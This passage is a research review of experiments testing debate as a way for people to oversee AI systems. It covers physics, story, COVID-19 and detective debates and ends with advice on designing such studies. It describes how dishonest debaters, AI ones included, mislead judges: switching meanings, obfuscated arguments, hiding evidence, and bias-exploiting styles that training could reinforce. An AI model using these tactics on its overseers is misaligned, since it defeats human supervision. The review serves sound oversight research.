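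Irving and Askell wanted to know whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge, which is harder to test than whether honest people usually win. If researchers pick debaters at random, the honest side may win only because its opponents haven't learned to lie well. Subject experts may also be a poor choice, since many have only ever tried to tell the truth about their subject. Irving and Askell suggested letting debaters practise against each other and keeping those who won most often.

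They also worried about "tells", signs of lying that an AI system might not show. In their game about a hidden picture of a cat or dog, a judge could ask each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. The liar would have to invent details quickly, while the honest player could describe the real picture. An AI system might invent details easily, so catching a human liar this way wouldn't show that the method works on AI.

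Informal debates about theoretical computer science showed that the format matters a lot. In one, a layperson who had little chance to speak misunderstood the question and picked the dishonest debater. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest debater, including several people who only read the transcript.

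### Physics puzzles and slippery words

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse many people. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water. The bubble makes no real difference because its air weighs almost nothing.

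Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The early free-text debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. A dishonest debater could ignore a question or pretend not to understand it. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than others. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what that meant, then asked a different question to take control of the discussion. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered.

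The team therefore structured the debates so that each side supported its answer with a few short claims and objected to the other side's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and this continued until the judge had only a narrow point to decide.

Dishonest debaters then found a way out through ambiguity. Suppose an iceberg with air trapped inside it floats in a full tub, and the air escapes. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases and the tub overflows. Whether this is right depends on what "the iceberg" means:

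- If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because more of the ice is now underwater. But water has filled the space that the trapped air took up, so the tub doesn't overflow.
- If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow. But there is no increase, because the weight has hardly changed.

A dishonest debater could use the first meaning when defending the increase and the second when defending the overflow. Opponents couldn't reliably explain this switch to a judge within the 250-character limit on each argument.

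Barnes and colleagues proposed a kind of cross-examination to stop this. Researchers could save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent could later ask that copy what the statement meant. A witness in court can often guess where a lawyer's questions are leading, but the copy doesn't know which step the opponent plans to attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the overflow. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the increase. If it answers differently when asked again, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

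Human debaters can't be copied, so they needed a substitute for questioning an earlier copy of a debater. If a debater gave an unexpected answer about an earlier statement, the two sides could replay the debate from that point. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could otherwise keep going back. Another plan was to put the question to a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in several of their debates, though their impression is weaker evidence than a comparison of judges' accuracy with and without it.

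### Errors that neither side can find

Cross-examination helps an honest debater who knows roughly where the argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes a different problem, which they call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the argument leads to a false conclusion, but neither can find the error.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had managed to factor. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but don't reveal what divides it. It is in fact the product of two large primes, so exactly one of them is smaller than its square root. Suppose the judge knows none of this, and a dishonest debater says that the number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors below the square root into two ranges, each equally likely to contain the real one, and makes two claims:

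1. There is no prime factor in the lower range.
2. There is no prime factor in the upper range.

One claim is false, but the honest debater has to guess which. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range in the same way. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 small ranges, only one of which contains the factor, so the honest debater has about a 0.1 per cent chance of having reached it. The judge checks the last claim, almost certainly finds it true, and decides for the dishonest debater.

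In the original proposal's prime-counting example, a perfect player could always name the half that contained the error, but here a debater who could do that reliably could factor the number.

Judges can't solve the problem by rejecting every long argument, because an honest argument may also need a thousand steps. A dishonest opponent can then insist that one of those steps must be wrong without knowing which. A judge who checks a few steps will find no errors in the honest argument, but will almost always find none in the dishonest one either.

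Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the RSA example to fool a careful judge. The honest debater could explain that finding a factor is far harder than showing that one exists, so nobody should be impressed when an opponent fails to find it. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. A dishonest debater could choose a related claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and had about an even chance of being true otherwise. The debater could then argue that this claim was true and implied the answer, and repeat the process for each new step. Honest arguments could look just as unwieldy, and some had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out.

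One reason is that experts often know an answer without having a short argument that a layperson could check. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may sense that one approach will lead to trouble, but the judge can't verify that feeling.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. This is a serious problem for the original proposal, but the evidence comes from a small group of people testing one another. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors, the reply was "Not systematically". Better physicists might have found some of them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) mentions later designs, such as prover-estimator debate, that try to protect the honest side.

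### Written arguments about stories

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) chose a task in which the evidence was easier to check. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, they used multiple-choice questions about stories, mostly science fiction of around 5,000 words. They hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read the stories and argue for right or wrong answers, supporting each argument with up to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

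The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and others saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations but no arguments. A quarter of those who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

These writers had not replied to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of replies, written by ten professional writers. The researchers tried out 32 judges, kept the better half, and gave them up to five minutes for each decision. After reading the replies, judges chose the right answer 72.2 per cent of the time and the wrong one 20.7 per cent, and otherwise abstained. With the same kind of material but no arguments, they were right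 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.5 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, and it shrank when the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure.

The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and replies above 7 out of 10 on average, so bad writing doesn't seem to explain the result. The judges may not have needed the arguments, because they could search the story themselves. The judges also couldn't ask questions, and a writer who made a misleading reply knew the opponent couldn't answer it.

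### The New York University experiment

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) changed all three conditions. It used questions from the same collection of stories, but the judge could not open the story, could question the debaters, and decided when the debate ended.

Nineteen people took part. Twelve were undergraduates on the New York University debate team, all with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were researchers on the project, three of whom had debated competitively, and the last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. Everyone both debated and judged, but nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

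The researchers picked questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that careful readers got right. They randomly assigned one debater the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then they took turns. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. Software highlighted genuine quotations so that judges could recognize invented ones, though debaters could still lie about what a passage meant. Judges saw the two statements in each round only after both debaters had finished, so they couldn't identify the liar by who took longer to write.

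After each round, the judge estimated the probability that each answer was right and could ask for another round in exchange for a small score penalty. In the consultancies used for comparison, the expert defended the correct answer about half the time and had twice as much space per turn, so the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Number held | 154 | 96 |
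| Judge chose the right answer | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story quoted | 3.5% | 5.8% |

The difference in accuracy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). With samples of this size, the true advantage of debate could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. Because some questions were doubtful, the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5 per cent. Judges of debates were better calibrated than judges of consultancies, but still overconfident. When debate judges were at least 95 per cent sure, they were right 88 per cent of the time.

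Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. If half the consultants were honest, judges must have been right in about 88 per cent of the honest consultancies to reach 74 per cent overall, which is slightly better than they did in the debates. Debate therefore seems to help by limiting how often a dishonest expert misleads the judge, and it may be of little use with an expert who is nearly always honest. On these figures, a consultant would have to defend the right answer about 86 per cent of the time for judges to do as well as they did in debates, assuming they judged in the same way.

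### The same question with and without an opponent

One question in the experiment was why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the comic spy story "The Cool War", sold weapons to two Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

In the debate, the dishonest side quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." He seems to be confessing his motive, and the judge at first leaned towards the wrong answer. But the honest side quoted a later passage in which the Cubans, now under arrest, complain that a fat little Russian had framed them. It also showed that Pashkov had left their invoice in a stolen car. After three rounds the judge was 99 per cent sure of the right answer.

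In the consultancy, a dishonest consultant relied on the same line about disturbance. The judge suspected something was missing and asked what someone defending the other answer would quote. The consultant admitted that the police had caught the Cubans with weapons, but left out their complaint and the invoice in the car. The judge asked for more quotations, including the start and end of the story, but these didn't help. After eleven speeches the judge chose the wrong answer with 60 per cent confidence, suspecting that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

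Michael and colleagues picked this example because it shows the contrast well, so it isn't typical. But it shows why suspicion isn't enough. The judge asked good questions but couldn't ask for a passage without knowing it existed.

### Why judges got it wrong

Michael and colleagues read every debate and consultancy that ended in a mistake and recorded the reasons. A mistake could have several. These were some of the most important:

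| Reason | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | Not applicable | 52% |
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side exploited the judge's mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
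| Debaters did not answer each other | 21% | 0% |
| Judge stopped immediately after switching sides | 8% | 4% |

There were only about 25 mistakes of each kind, so 46 per cent of the wrong debates is about 11 debates. Members of the research team classified the mistakes, and several of them had debated or judged.

Stopping too early was the judges' easiest mistake to prevent. A judge who decides after the opening statements hasn't heard either debater answer the other, and is effectively judging two consultancies. A judge who changes their mind and stops at once gives the opposing debater no chance to answer the argument that changed it. Requiring another round in both cases would take little effort.

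It is less clear what to do about honest debaters who miss evidence. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to miss less of it, which would make debate more accurate. But training would presumably improve the dishonest debaters too, and we can't tell from the debates that judges got wrong which side would gain more. The dishonest debaters may also have missed good strategies, but those mistakes are harder to find because the judge usually still chooses the right answer.

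Michael and colleagues compared people with a weaker debater, OpenAI's GPT-4. Judges were right in 78 per cent of its debates and 80 per cent of its consultancies. The researchers take this as a sign that greater skill makes debate more accurate and consultancy less so. The figures fit that view, but judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly between GPT-4's debates and its consultancies, or between either of these and the human results. GPT-4 also differed from the students in ways other than skill. It often reused quotations, and its training to be helpful and honest may have made it unusually bad at lying.

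### Lies that judges chose to punish

Under the original proposal, a judge should automatically vote against a debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues left this rule out because an honest debater might misread a story and say something false by accident. They told judges only to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct.

Judges usually turned sharply against a debater caught in an obvious lie. This makes sense even for a judge who doesn't care about punishing anyone, because the debater with the wrong answer has more reason to lie. A lie is therefore evidence that the liar's answer is wrong, but it isn't conclusive. In at least one debate, the debater with the correct answer lied on purpose because it seemed likely to help. Debaters with the correct answer who were caught saying something false contributed to 8 per cent of judges' mistakes.

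Judges developed this norm without being told to, but they had a lot of shared experience. The participants judged and debated many times, learned the correct answer after each debate, and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Most also came from competitive debating, where some organisations give a loss to a debater who distorts evidence. A judge recruited for a single afternoon might be more forgiving.

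### How far the result reaches

The researchers didn't randomly assign sessions to debate or consultancy. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy comparison only in June, and some participants joined or left in between. If the later judges were worse, debate would look better than it was. The difference between debate and consultancy remained significant after the researchers adjusted for who was judging (p = 0.0487), but that adjustment can't remove every effect of timing. By June, the regular judges had months of practice with debates and none with consultancies, which would favour debate. But they had also learned a lot about how people lie about these stories, which would help them in consultancies. Running both kinds of session in random order from the start would have avoided the problem.

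The debaters knew more than the judge because they had the story, and the judge could have caught up by reading it. Once the honest debater quoted the line about the framed Cubans, any adult could see why it mattered. In the physics debates, the judges lacked the concepts they needed to follow the argument, and a quotation couldn't supply them. This difference may be why Michael and colleagues saw little sign of obfuscated arguments in the story debates. Their result is good evidence that debate helps when someone is hiding checkable facts, but much weaker evidence that it helps judges who can't understand the facts when they see them.

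The judges also had no prior opinions to overcome. In 91 per cent of debates, they began with between 45 and 55 per cent confidence in each answer, as one would expect with an obscure story. A well-chosen quotation might not change the mind of a judge who has held a view on immigration for twenty years.

The effect of the debate team's experience is also hard to judge, because no comparable group of untrained people argued the same questions. The writers in the studies by Parrish and colleagues weren't chosen for debating experience, and their arguments didn't help judges, but those judges, unlike the ones in the New York experiment, could see the story and couldn't ask questions. Three of the New York researchers had no competitive experience, but three people are too few for a comparison, and they knew the project unusually well.

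Competitive experience probably made the dishonest side stronger. Students who regularly defend whichever side they are assigned are used to sounding sure, and the consultants' 40 per cent success rate shows that participants could lie well. Experience may have helped the honest side less, since finding the decisive line in a story depends more on careful reading than on debating. The students may also have been better judges than most people, because they had played the liar themselves and knew what to look for. Since the same people debated and judged, the 84 per cent doesn't measure how well ordinary judges would do against debaters this skilled.

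## How well do people judge AI advocates?

Most people who supervise AI systems won't have the New York students' debating experience. In several newer experiments, AI models argue assigned positions and people recruited online decide which position is right.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had views. Of their 68 American judges, half held mainstream views and half thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

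The judges decided whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, read three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then answered again. They could question the AI advocates, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The advocates could cite web sources, some accurate and some not, and the judges had to rely on what the advocates told them about those sources.

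| Share of answers that were right | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The paper's summary reports a 15.2 per cent improvement from debate for mainstream judges, but that figure is the gap between their final scores after debate and after consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, and about half of the gap arose because consultancy lowered it. For sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

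Consultancy did badly because judges often believed a consultant who was wrong. If we combine the subgroups that Rahman and colleagues report, judges finished with the right answer about 84 per cent of the time when the consultant defended it, and about 37 per cent of the time when the consultant defended the wrong one. On those figures, a consultant who was right 70 per cent of the time would serve judges as well as a debate did. In the New York experiment, a consultant would have had to be right about 86 per cent of the time to match debate, so debate had a smaller advantage in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

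Consultancy also left judges overconfident. A Brier score measures this by averaging the squared gap between a judge's stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancies they scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50 per cent" every time.

The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness, though. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them to judge debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were more careful than the consultancy judges, and more practised. They didn't know much more about COVID-19 at the start (63.2 against 61.4 per cent), but they may well have been better at weighing arguments. The debate judges' rise from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent doesn't depend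 on this comparison, but it does come from unusually careful judges.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about stubborn opinions than its design suggests. Sceptical and mainstream judges began with almost the same accuracy, so a person's general view of COVID-19 evidently had little bearing on whether they were right about cloth masks. Judges' confidence about the particular claim is more informative. Debate corrected 62 per cent of the wrong answers that judges had held with low confidence, but only 33 per cent of those held with high confidence.

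### Facts that judges half know

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used questions about science and technology that most people have only a vague impression of. The experiment had several versions, with 507 participants in total. The advocates were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The correct answer was that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The wrong answer was that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided the idea wasn't viable. The debater defending the wrong answer had to argue as though nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and the opponent could cite Concorde as a counterexample.

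Debate judges chose an answer, read three rounds of debate, and chose again. They could not ask questions, whereas the consultancy judges could question their consultant.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right at the start | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right at the end | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Started wrong and switched to the right answer | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Started right and switched to the wrong answer | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |

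The rise in accuracy after debate was statistically significant, and the small fall after consultancy was not. But the two groups started ten points apart, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is. The debate judges began below 50 per cent, the score expected from random guessing, so their accuracy would have risen by almost nine points even if the debate had only confused them into guessing. Comparing only the final scores avoids this problem, but with groups this small, the gap between 57.6 and 48.8 per cent could easily be due to chance.

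The last two rows of the table are better evidence for debate. Among judges who read a debate, 35 per cent of those who started with the wrong answer changed their minds, compared with 11 per cent of those who started with the right one. Judges who were just guessing would have switched about equally often in both directions, as the consultancy judges roughly did (41 and 44 per cent). If the consultancy judges had switched at the debate judges' rates, about 63 per cent would have finished with the right answer.

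This calculation assumes that wrong answers were equally easy to correct in both groups, which may not be true. Nearly half of the debate judges were initially wrong about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, compared with 40 per cent of the consultancy judges. The consultancy judges also earned less, an average of £11.48 an hour compared with £16.93, and may have put in less effort.

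Two other groups read the same debates before discussing them, so the experiment measured the effect of reading a debate in three groups. Accuracy rose by 16 points in the group above, 11 in the second and 4 in the third. Across all three groups, it rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent, and with 324 people that final score is clearly better than guessing. A gain of about ten points is therefore a more realistic estimate than the headline figure.

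The researchers also tested whether a debate taught judges anything beyond the question debated. They had 89 people read about one question and then answer a different one on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Participants were right 58.4 per cent of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the score was not significantly better than chance.

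Even the better results are well below the 84 per cent that judges reached in the New York story debates. The questions were different, so the gap could have many causes, but one is probably that the New York judges could see which quotations were genuine. If one model describes Concorde's passenger flights, another denies that such aircraft existed, and the judge has promised not to look anything up, the judge can only decide which model sounds better informed.

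### Do groups of judges do better?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also reports simulated group verdicts. The researchers sorted 216 of the judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out what each group would have decided. By simple majority, the groups would have been right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. With votes weighted by the judges' confidence, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 per cent.

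The weighted vote was the most accurate method the researchers tried with human judges, but it beat the simple majority in only two of 72 groups. The gain from having three judges was also about as large as expected if their mistakes were independent. If each judge is right 59 per cent of the time, a majority of three such judges will be right about 63 per cent of the time.

The average combines groups with very different results. In half of them, most members began with the correct general belief, and a simple vote after the debate gave the right answer 83 per cent of the time. In the other half, most members began with the wrong belief, and the vote was right only 42 per cent of the time. The researchers had deliberately recruited similar numbers of judges with each belief. On a question that most of the public gets wrong, a randomly drawn panel would more often have a majority who began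 with the wrong belief, and adding members would tend to make a wrong vote more likely.

Discussing a debate didn't measurably improve people's accuracy in judging it. In one version, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another version, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, and any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Competitive debate panels that confer before they vote have more expertise than these groups, but conferring may also make them more confident without making them more accurate.

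### Persuasive style in detective stories

In these experiments, both debaters in a round had much the same instructions about how to argue. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side argues in a style that exploits a known weakness in human judgement.

The experiment used four short detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent character whom earlier readers had most often suspected. The format borrowed from Public Forum and another American debate event. Each debater was told to stick to the facts of the story and gave an account of the case, then an argument, then a rebuttal. The 369 judges each read one debate without seeing the story and earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

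In most of the debates, one side used one of four styles:

- anchoring, which keeps returning to the facts that the judge heard first;
- fallacies, such as treating one event as the cause of another because it came earlier;
- jargon, meaning legal or technical language that adds no substance;
- verbosity, meaning a longer speech, with an additional supporting reason.

Each style sometimes helped the side with the right answer and sometimes the side with the wrong one. Overall, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The side that spoke first was chosen by 66.9 per cent of judges when it used one of the styles and by 49.7 per cent when its opponent did. Liu and colleagues report half of this gap of about 17 points as the effect of one side's using a style.

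That calculation assumes that a style helps both sides equally compared with a plain debate. The plain debates don't fit this assumption well, because 70.8 per cent of their judges chose the side that spoke first, slightly more than when that side used a style. This may be chance, since only 72 people judged plain debates. Still, the effect of adding a style to a plain debate is less certain than the effect of moving it from one side to the other.

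The estimates for single styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant, and the experiment doesn't show which style works best. The verbosity result can also be read more favorably to the judges, since being swayed by an extra reason is somewhat excusable.

Few judges recognised the styles. About 55 per cent reported some biased arguing in the debates that contained one, but so did 49 per cent in the plain debates. Only 30 per cent identified the side that had used the style, and 11 per cent identified the style itself. Judges who identified the side had chosen it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising the style helped people discount it. But judges were asked about bias after giving their verdict, and somebody who has just rejected an argument may be readier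 to call it biased. Judges who identified the side were no better at finding the culprit in the case, and experience of judging debates did not reliably protect people from the styles either.

Liu and colleagues tried each debate on six AI models before showing it to people, and kept it only if the style moved at least one model towards the side using it and moved none away. The 8.6 points therefore describe styles that had already swayed at least one model. Ordinary jargon or wordiness would probably have less effect, so the figure isn't an estimate of how much style matters in a typical debate. The selection is still fairly realistic for oversight, since a debater trained to win would also keep whatever had worked on its judges.

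The other limit is that each story was run in only one speaking order, so the effect of order can't be separated from the difficulty of the story. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side with the right answer spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second, and Liu and colleagues treat this as a real advantage of speaking first. But the right side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the first pair may just have been easier. Among the judges who explained their decisions, accuracy was 72 and 66 per cent in the first pair, and 51 and 29 per cent in the second. Even if order made no difference, assigning it at random would have given a one in six chance that the right side spoke first in the two easiest stories. Running every story in both orders would have separated the two effects.

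The apparent benefit of relying on physical evidence also depends on the story. Judges who said they had relied on it were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Most of that difference comes from a story about a stolen necklace, in which the thief's high heels had marked the carpet and the innocent suspect had pockets large enough to hold the necklace. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Telling judges to look for physical clues would help only when the clues point clearly to the culprit.

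### How debate can help while style distorts it

| | Rahman and colleagues | *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this claim about COVID-19 true? | Which of two statements about science or technology is true? | Which suspect did it? |
| Why the debaters knew more | Web sources, plus the model's own knowledge | The model's own knowledge | They had the whole story |
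| Judges' prior views | Strong on COVID-19 in general, weaker on the specific claim | Vague, and about half of them mistaken | None |
| Could judges ask questions? | Yes | Not in debates | No |
| Measured before the debate? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Right after a debate | 70.1% | 57.6% in the main group | About 51% |

The detective experiment doesn't contradict the other two, because it tested something else. It had no consultancies and didn't record verdicts before the debate, so it can't show whether debate helped. Its judges were right about 51 per cent of the time with or without the styles. The styles hardly changed the average because the right and wrong sides used them equally often, so the harm in some debates offset the help in others.

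The same thing could happen in an experiment where debate clearly works. Suppose judges of plain debates are right 59 per cent of the time, and a style moves them 9 points toward the debater who uses it. They will be right 68 per cent of the time when the honest side uses it and 50 per cent when the dishonest side does. If both sides use it equally often, the average is still 59 per cent, and a researcher who looked only at the average would miss the style's effect. If only dishonest debaters used it, judges would do no better than chance.

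Style probably influences judges most when the evidence leaves them unsure. The detective debates were close to a toss-up, and people who can't tell which side has the better evidence may favor the one that sounds more thorough. Experienced trial judges can also be swayed by irrelevant information, as the experiments with settlement demands found. A debater who can point to something decisive, as the honest student did with the complaint that a fat little Russian had framed the Cubans, should be harder to beat with jargon. But none of these experiments tested this by varying the strength of the evidence.

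The experiments also gave conflicting results on whether to trust confident judges. In one analysis of the science and technology debates, judges were right 61 per cent of the time overall, while those who were at least 85 per cent sure were right 75 per cent of the time. In the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and confident judges were slightly more likely to side with whichever debater had used a style. Giving confident judges' votes extra weight would have improved accuracy in the first case but could have amplified the effect of style in the second. A supervisor who doesn't already know the answers can't easily tell which case applies.

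If people's verdicts serve as a training signal, a debater that wins more often with a particular style will learn to use it whichever side it is on. Both sides might then use the style, and its effects could cancel out. Or the judge could be left with two long, jargon-filled speeches in which the decisive fact is harder to find. Liu and colleagues gave a style to only one side at a time, so their experiment doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

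## How should an experiment with human stand-ins be run?

The New York University experiment is a good model for a new one. Most of its weaknesses, such as starting the consultancies months after the debates, would be easy to avoid if the whole experiment were planned in advance.

Suppose the debaters can read a long official report on why a ferry sank, but the judge can't. According to the report, it sank because the crew left a door open. The most tempting wrong answer is that the cargo shifted.

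### Whom to recruit and what to compare

Researchers need at least three groups of sessions on the same questions: debates between trained debaters, consultancies with those same debaters, and debates between untrained people of similar age and education. Comparing the first two groups shows whether an opponent helps the judge, and comparing the trained and untrained debates shows whether training matters. Extra debates between a trained debater and an untrained one would show whether training helps the honest side or the dishonest side more.

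Lawyers could replace the student debaters, and may be better at working from a long report. Subject experts are a riskier choice, since few have practised misleading people about their subject.

The usual form of consultancy is fairly easy for debate to beat, because the researchers make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recommends "open consultancy", in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, as a cleaner comparison. Open consultancy is also harder to beat. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that an AI model was right most of the time and let them question it. Showing them arguments for both answers first helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

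Open consultancy makes less sense with human consultants, since how often they choose the correct answer would depend mostly on what the researchers pay them for. Reporting judges' accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants is simpler. Readers can then work out how accurate judges would be with a consultant who is right 70 or 95 per cent of the time.

### Choosing the questions

Each question needs a known answer, a plausible wrong answer and some facts that the judge can check. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a coin toss that only the debaters saw, which would be useless because the judge would have no evidence about the result. The complete case for the true answer should also be too long to fit in the debate. If the ferry report contains the sentence "The open door caused the sinking", the honest debater will end the debate by quoting it.

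Some bad questions look fine until somebody tries to defend the wrong answer. Barnes and colleagues did not notice that several promising physics questions were underspecified until they wrote the dishonest argument and found it reasonable. They also had trouble with a question about slinkies, because videos showed what the toy did but nobody on the team could explain why. In the New York experiment, debaters rated the official answer as no better than its rival about 10 per cent of the time. Before accepting a question, researchers should therefore have one person write the best case for the wrong answer and another, who has read the whole document, say whether it is actually wrong.

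The judges shouldn't know the subject. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people did well with an AI model's help, and concluded that the people had probably supplied some knowledge that the model lacked. Researchers should have a few outsiders try each question without the document, and drop any question that the outsiders usually get right.

### Exchanging sides

A random draw should decide which team defends which answer. The teams should then swap answers and debate the same question again in front of a new judge. Random assignment balances skill only on average, so in a small experiment the best debaters could easily get the true answer too often. Swapping ensures that each team defends the true answer once. Carro and colleagues had AI debaters swap sides because some positions are easier to defend than others.

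The pair of results also helps to explain why a side won. Call the teams X and Y.

| Result of the two debates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The open door wins both | The true answer was easier to defend |
| The shifted cargo wins both | The question is faulty, or plays on a mistaken intuition |
| Team X wins both, or Team Y does | One team argued better, or one judge made a mistake |

The results on a single question can't show whether a team won both debates through skill or because a judge made a mistake. If judges are right 84 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, one team will win both debates on about 27 per cent of questions (2 × 0.84 × 0.16) even if all the teams are equally good. The evidence of skill is the same team repeatedly winning both debates on different questions.

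A drawback of exchanging sides is that each team has already heard the other's best arguments by the second debate, so a dishonest team can prepare an answer to the passage that defeated the dishonest side in the first. Researchers should compare accuracy in first and second debates, and should not announce any result until both are over.

Speaking order needs balancing too. Carro and colleagues found that when AI debaters took turns, the AI judge favoured the second speaker in all but one of the pairings. Human judges may differ, but balancing the order requires no extra debates. If Team X speaks first in both debates, each answer is defended first in one debate and second in the other. A coin toss for each question can decide which team is X.

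The opening statements should be simultaneous. Michael and colleagues chose this after their pilot sessions so that the first speaker couldn't set the terms of the debate. It also forces the dishonest side to produce a story before seeing the other side's argument.

### Preparation and the debate itself

Everyone should read the ferry report for the same length of time before learning their side, and then have equal time to prepare. They should use no other source, so that neither side can look stronger just by finding more of the evidence that favours it, as Mrs Ellis's landlord could.

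Software should mark exact quotations, as it did in New York. A rule from policy debate would help against selective quotation. If one debater quotes a sentence, the opponent should be able to show the judge the surrounding text without using their own allowance. Neither practice has strong experimental support, because Michael and colleagues ran no debates without verified quotations for comparison.

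Judges should be able to ask questions. Michael and colleagues tried debates that continued until both debaters agreed to stop. These often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been. Judges' basic confusions also went uncorrected. These observations are impressions from pilots, but the informal computer science debates went wrong in the same way.

The judge shouldn't be able to end the debate after the opening statements, or in any round that changed which answer they favour. This is meant to prevent the early stops that contributed to some of the mistaken verdicts in New York. Debates should be capped at perhaps eight rounds, in case a judge keeps changing their mind.

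### Training the judges

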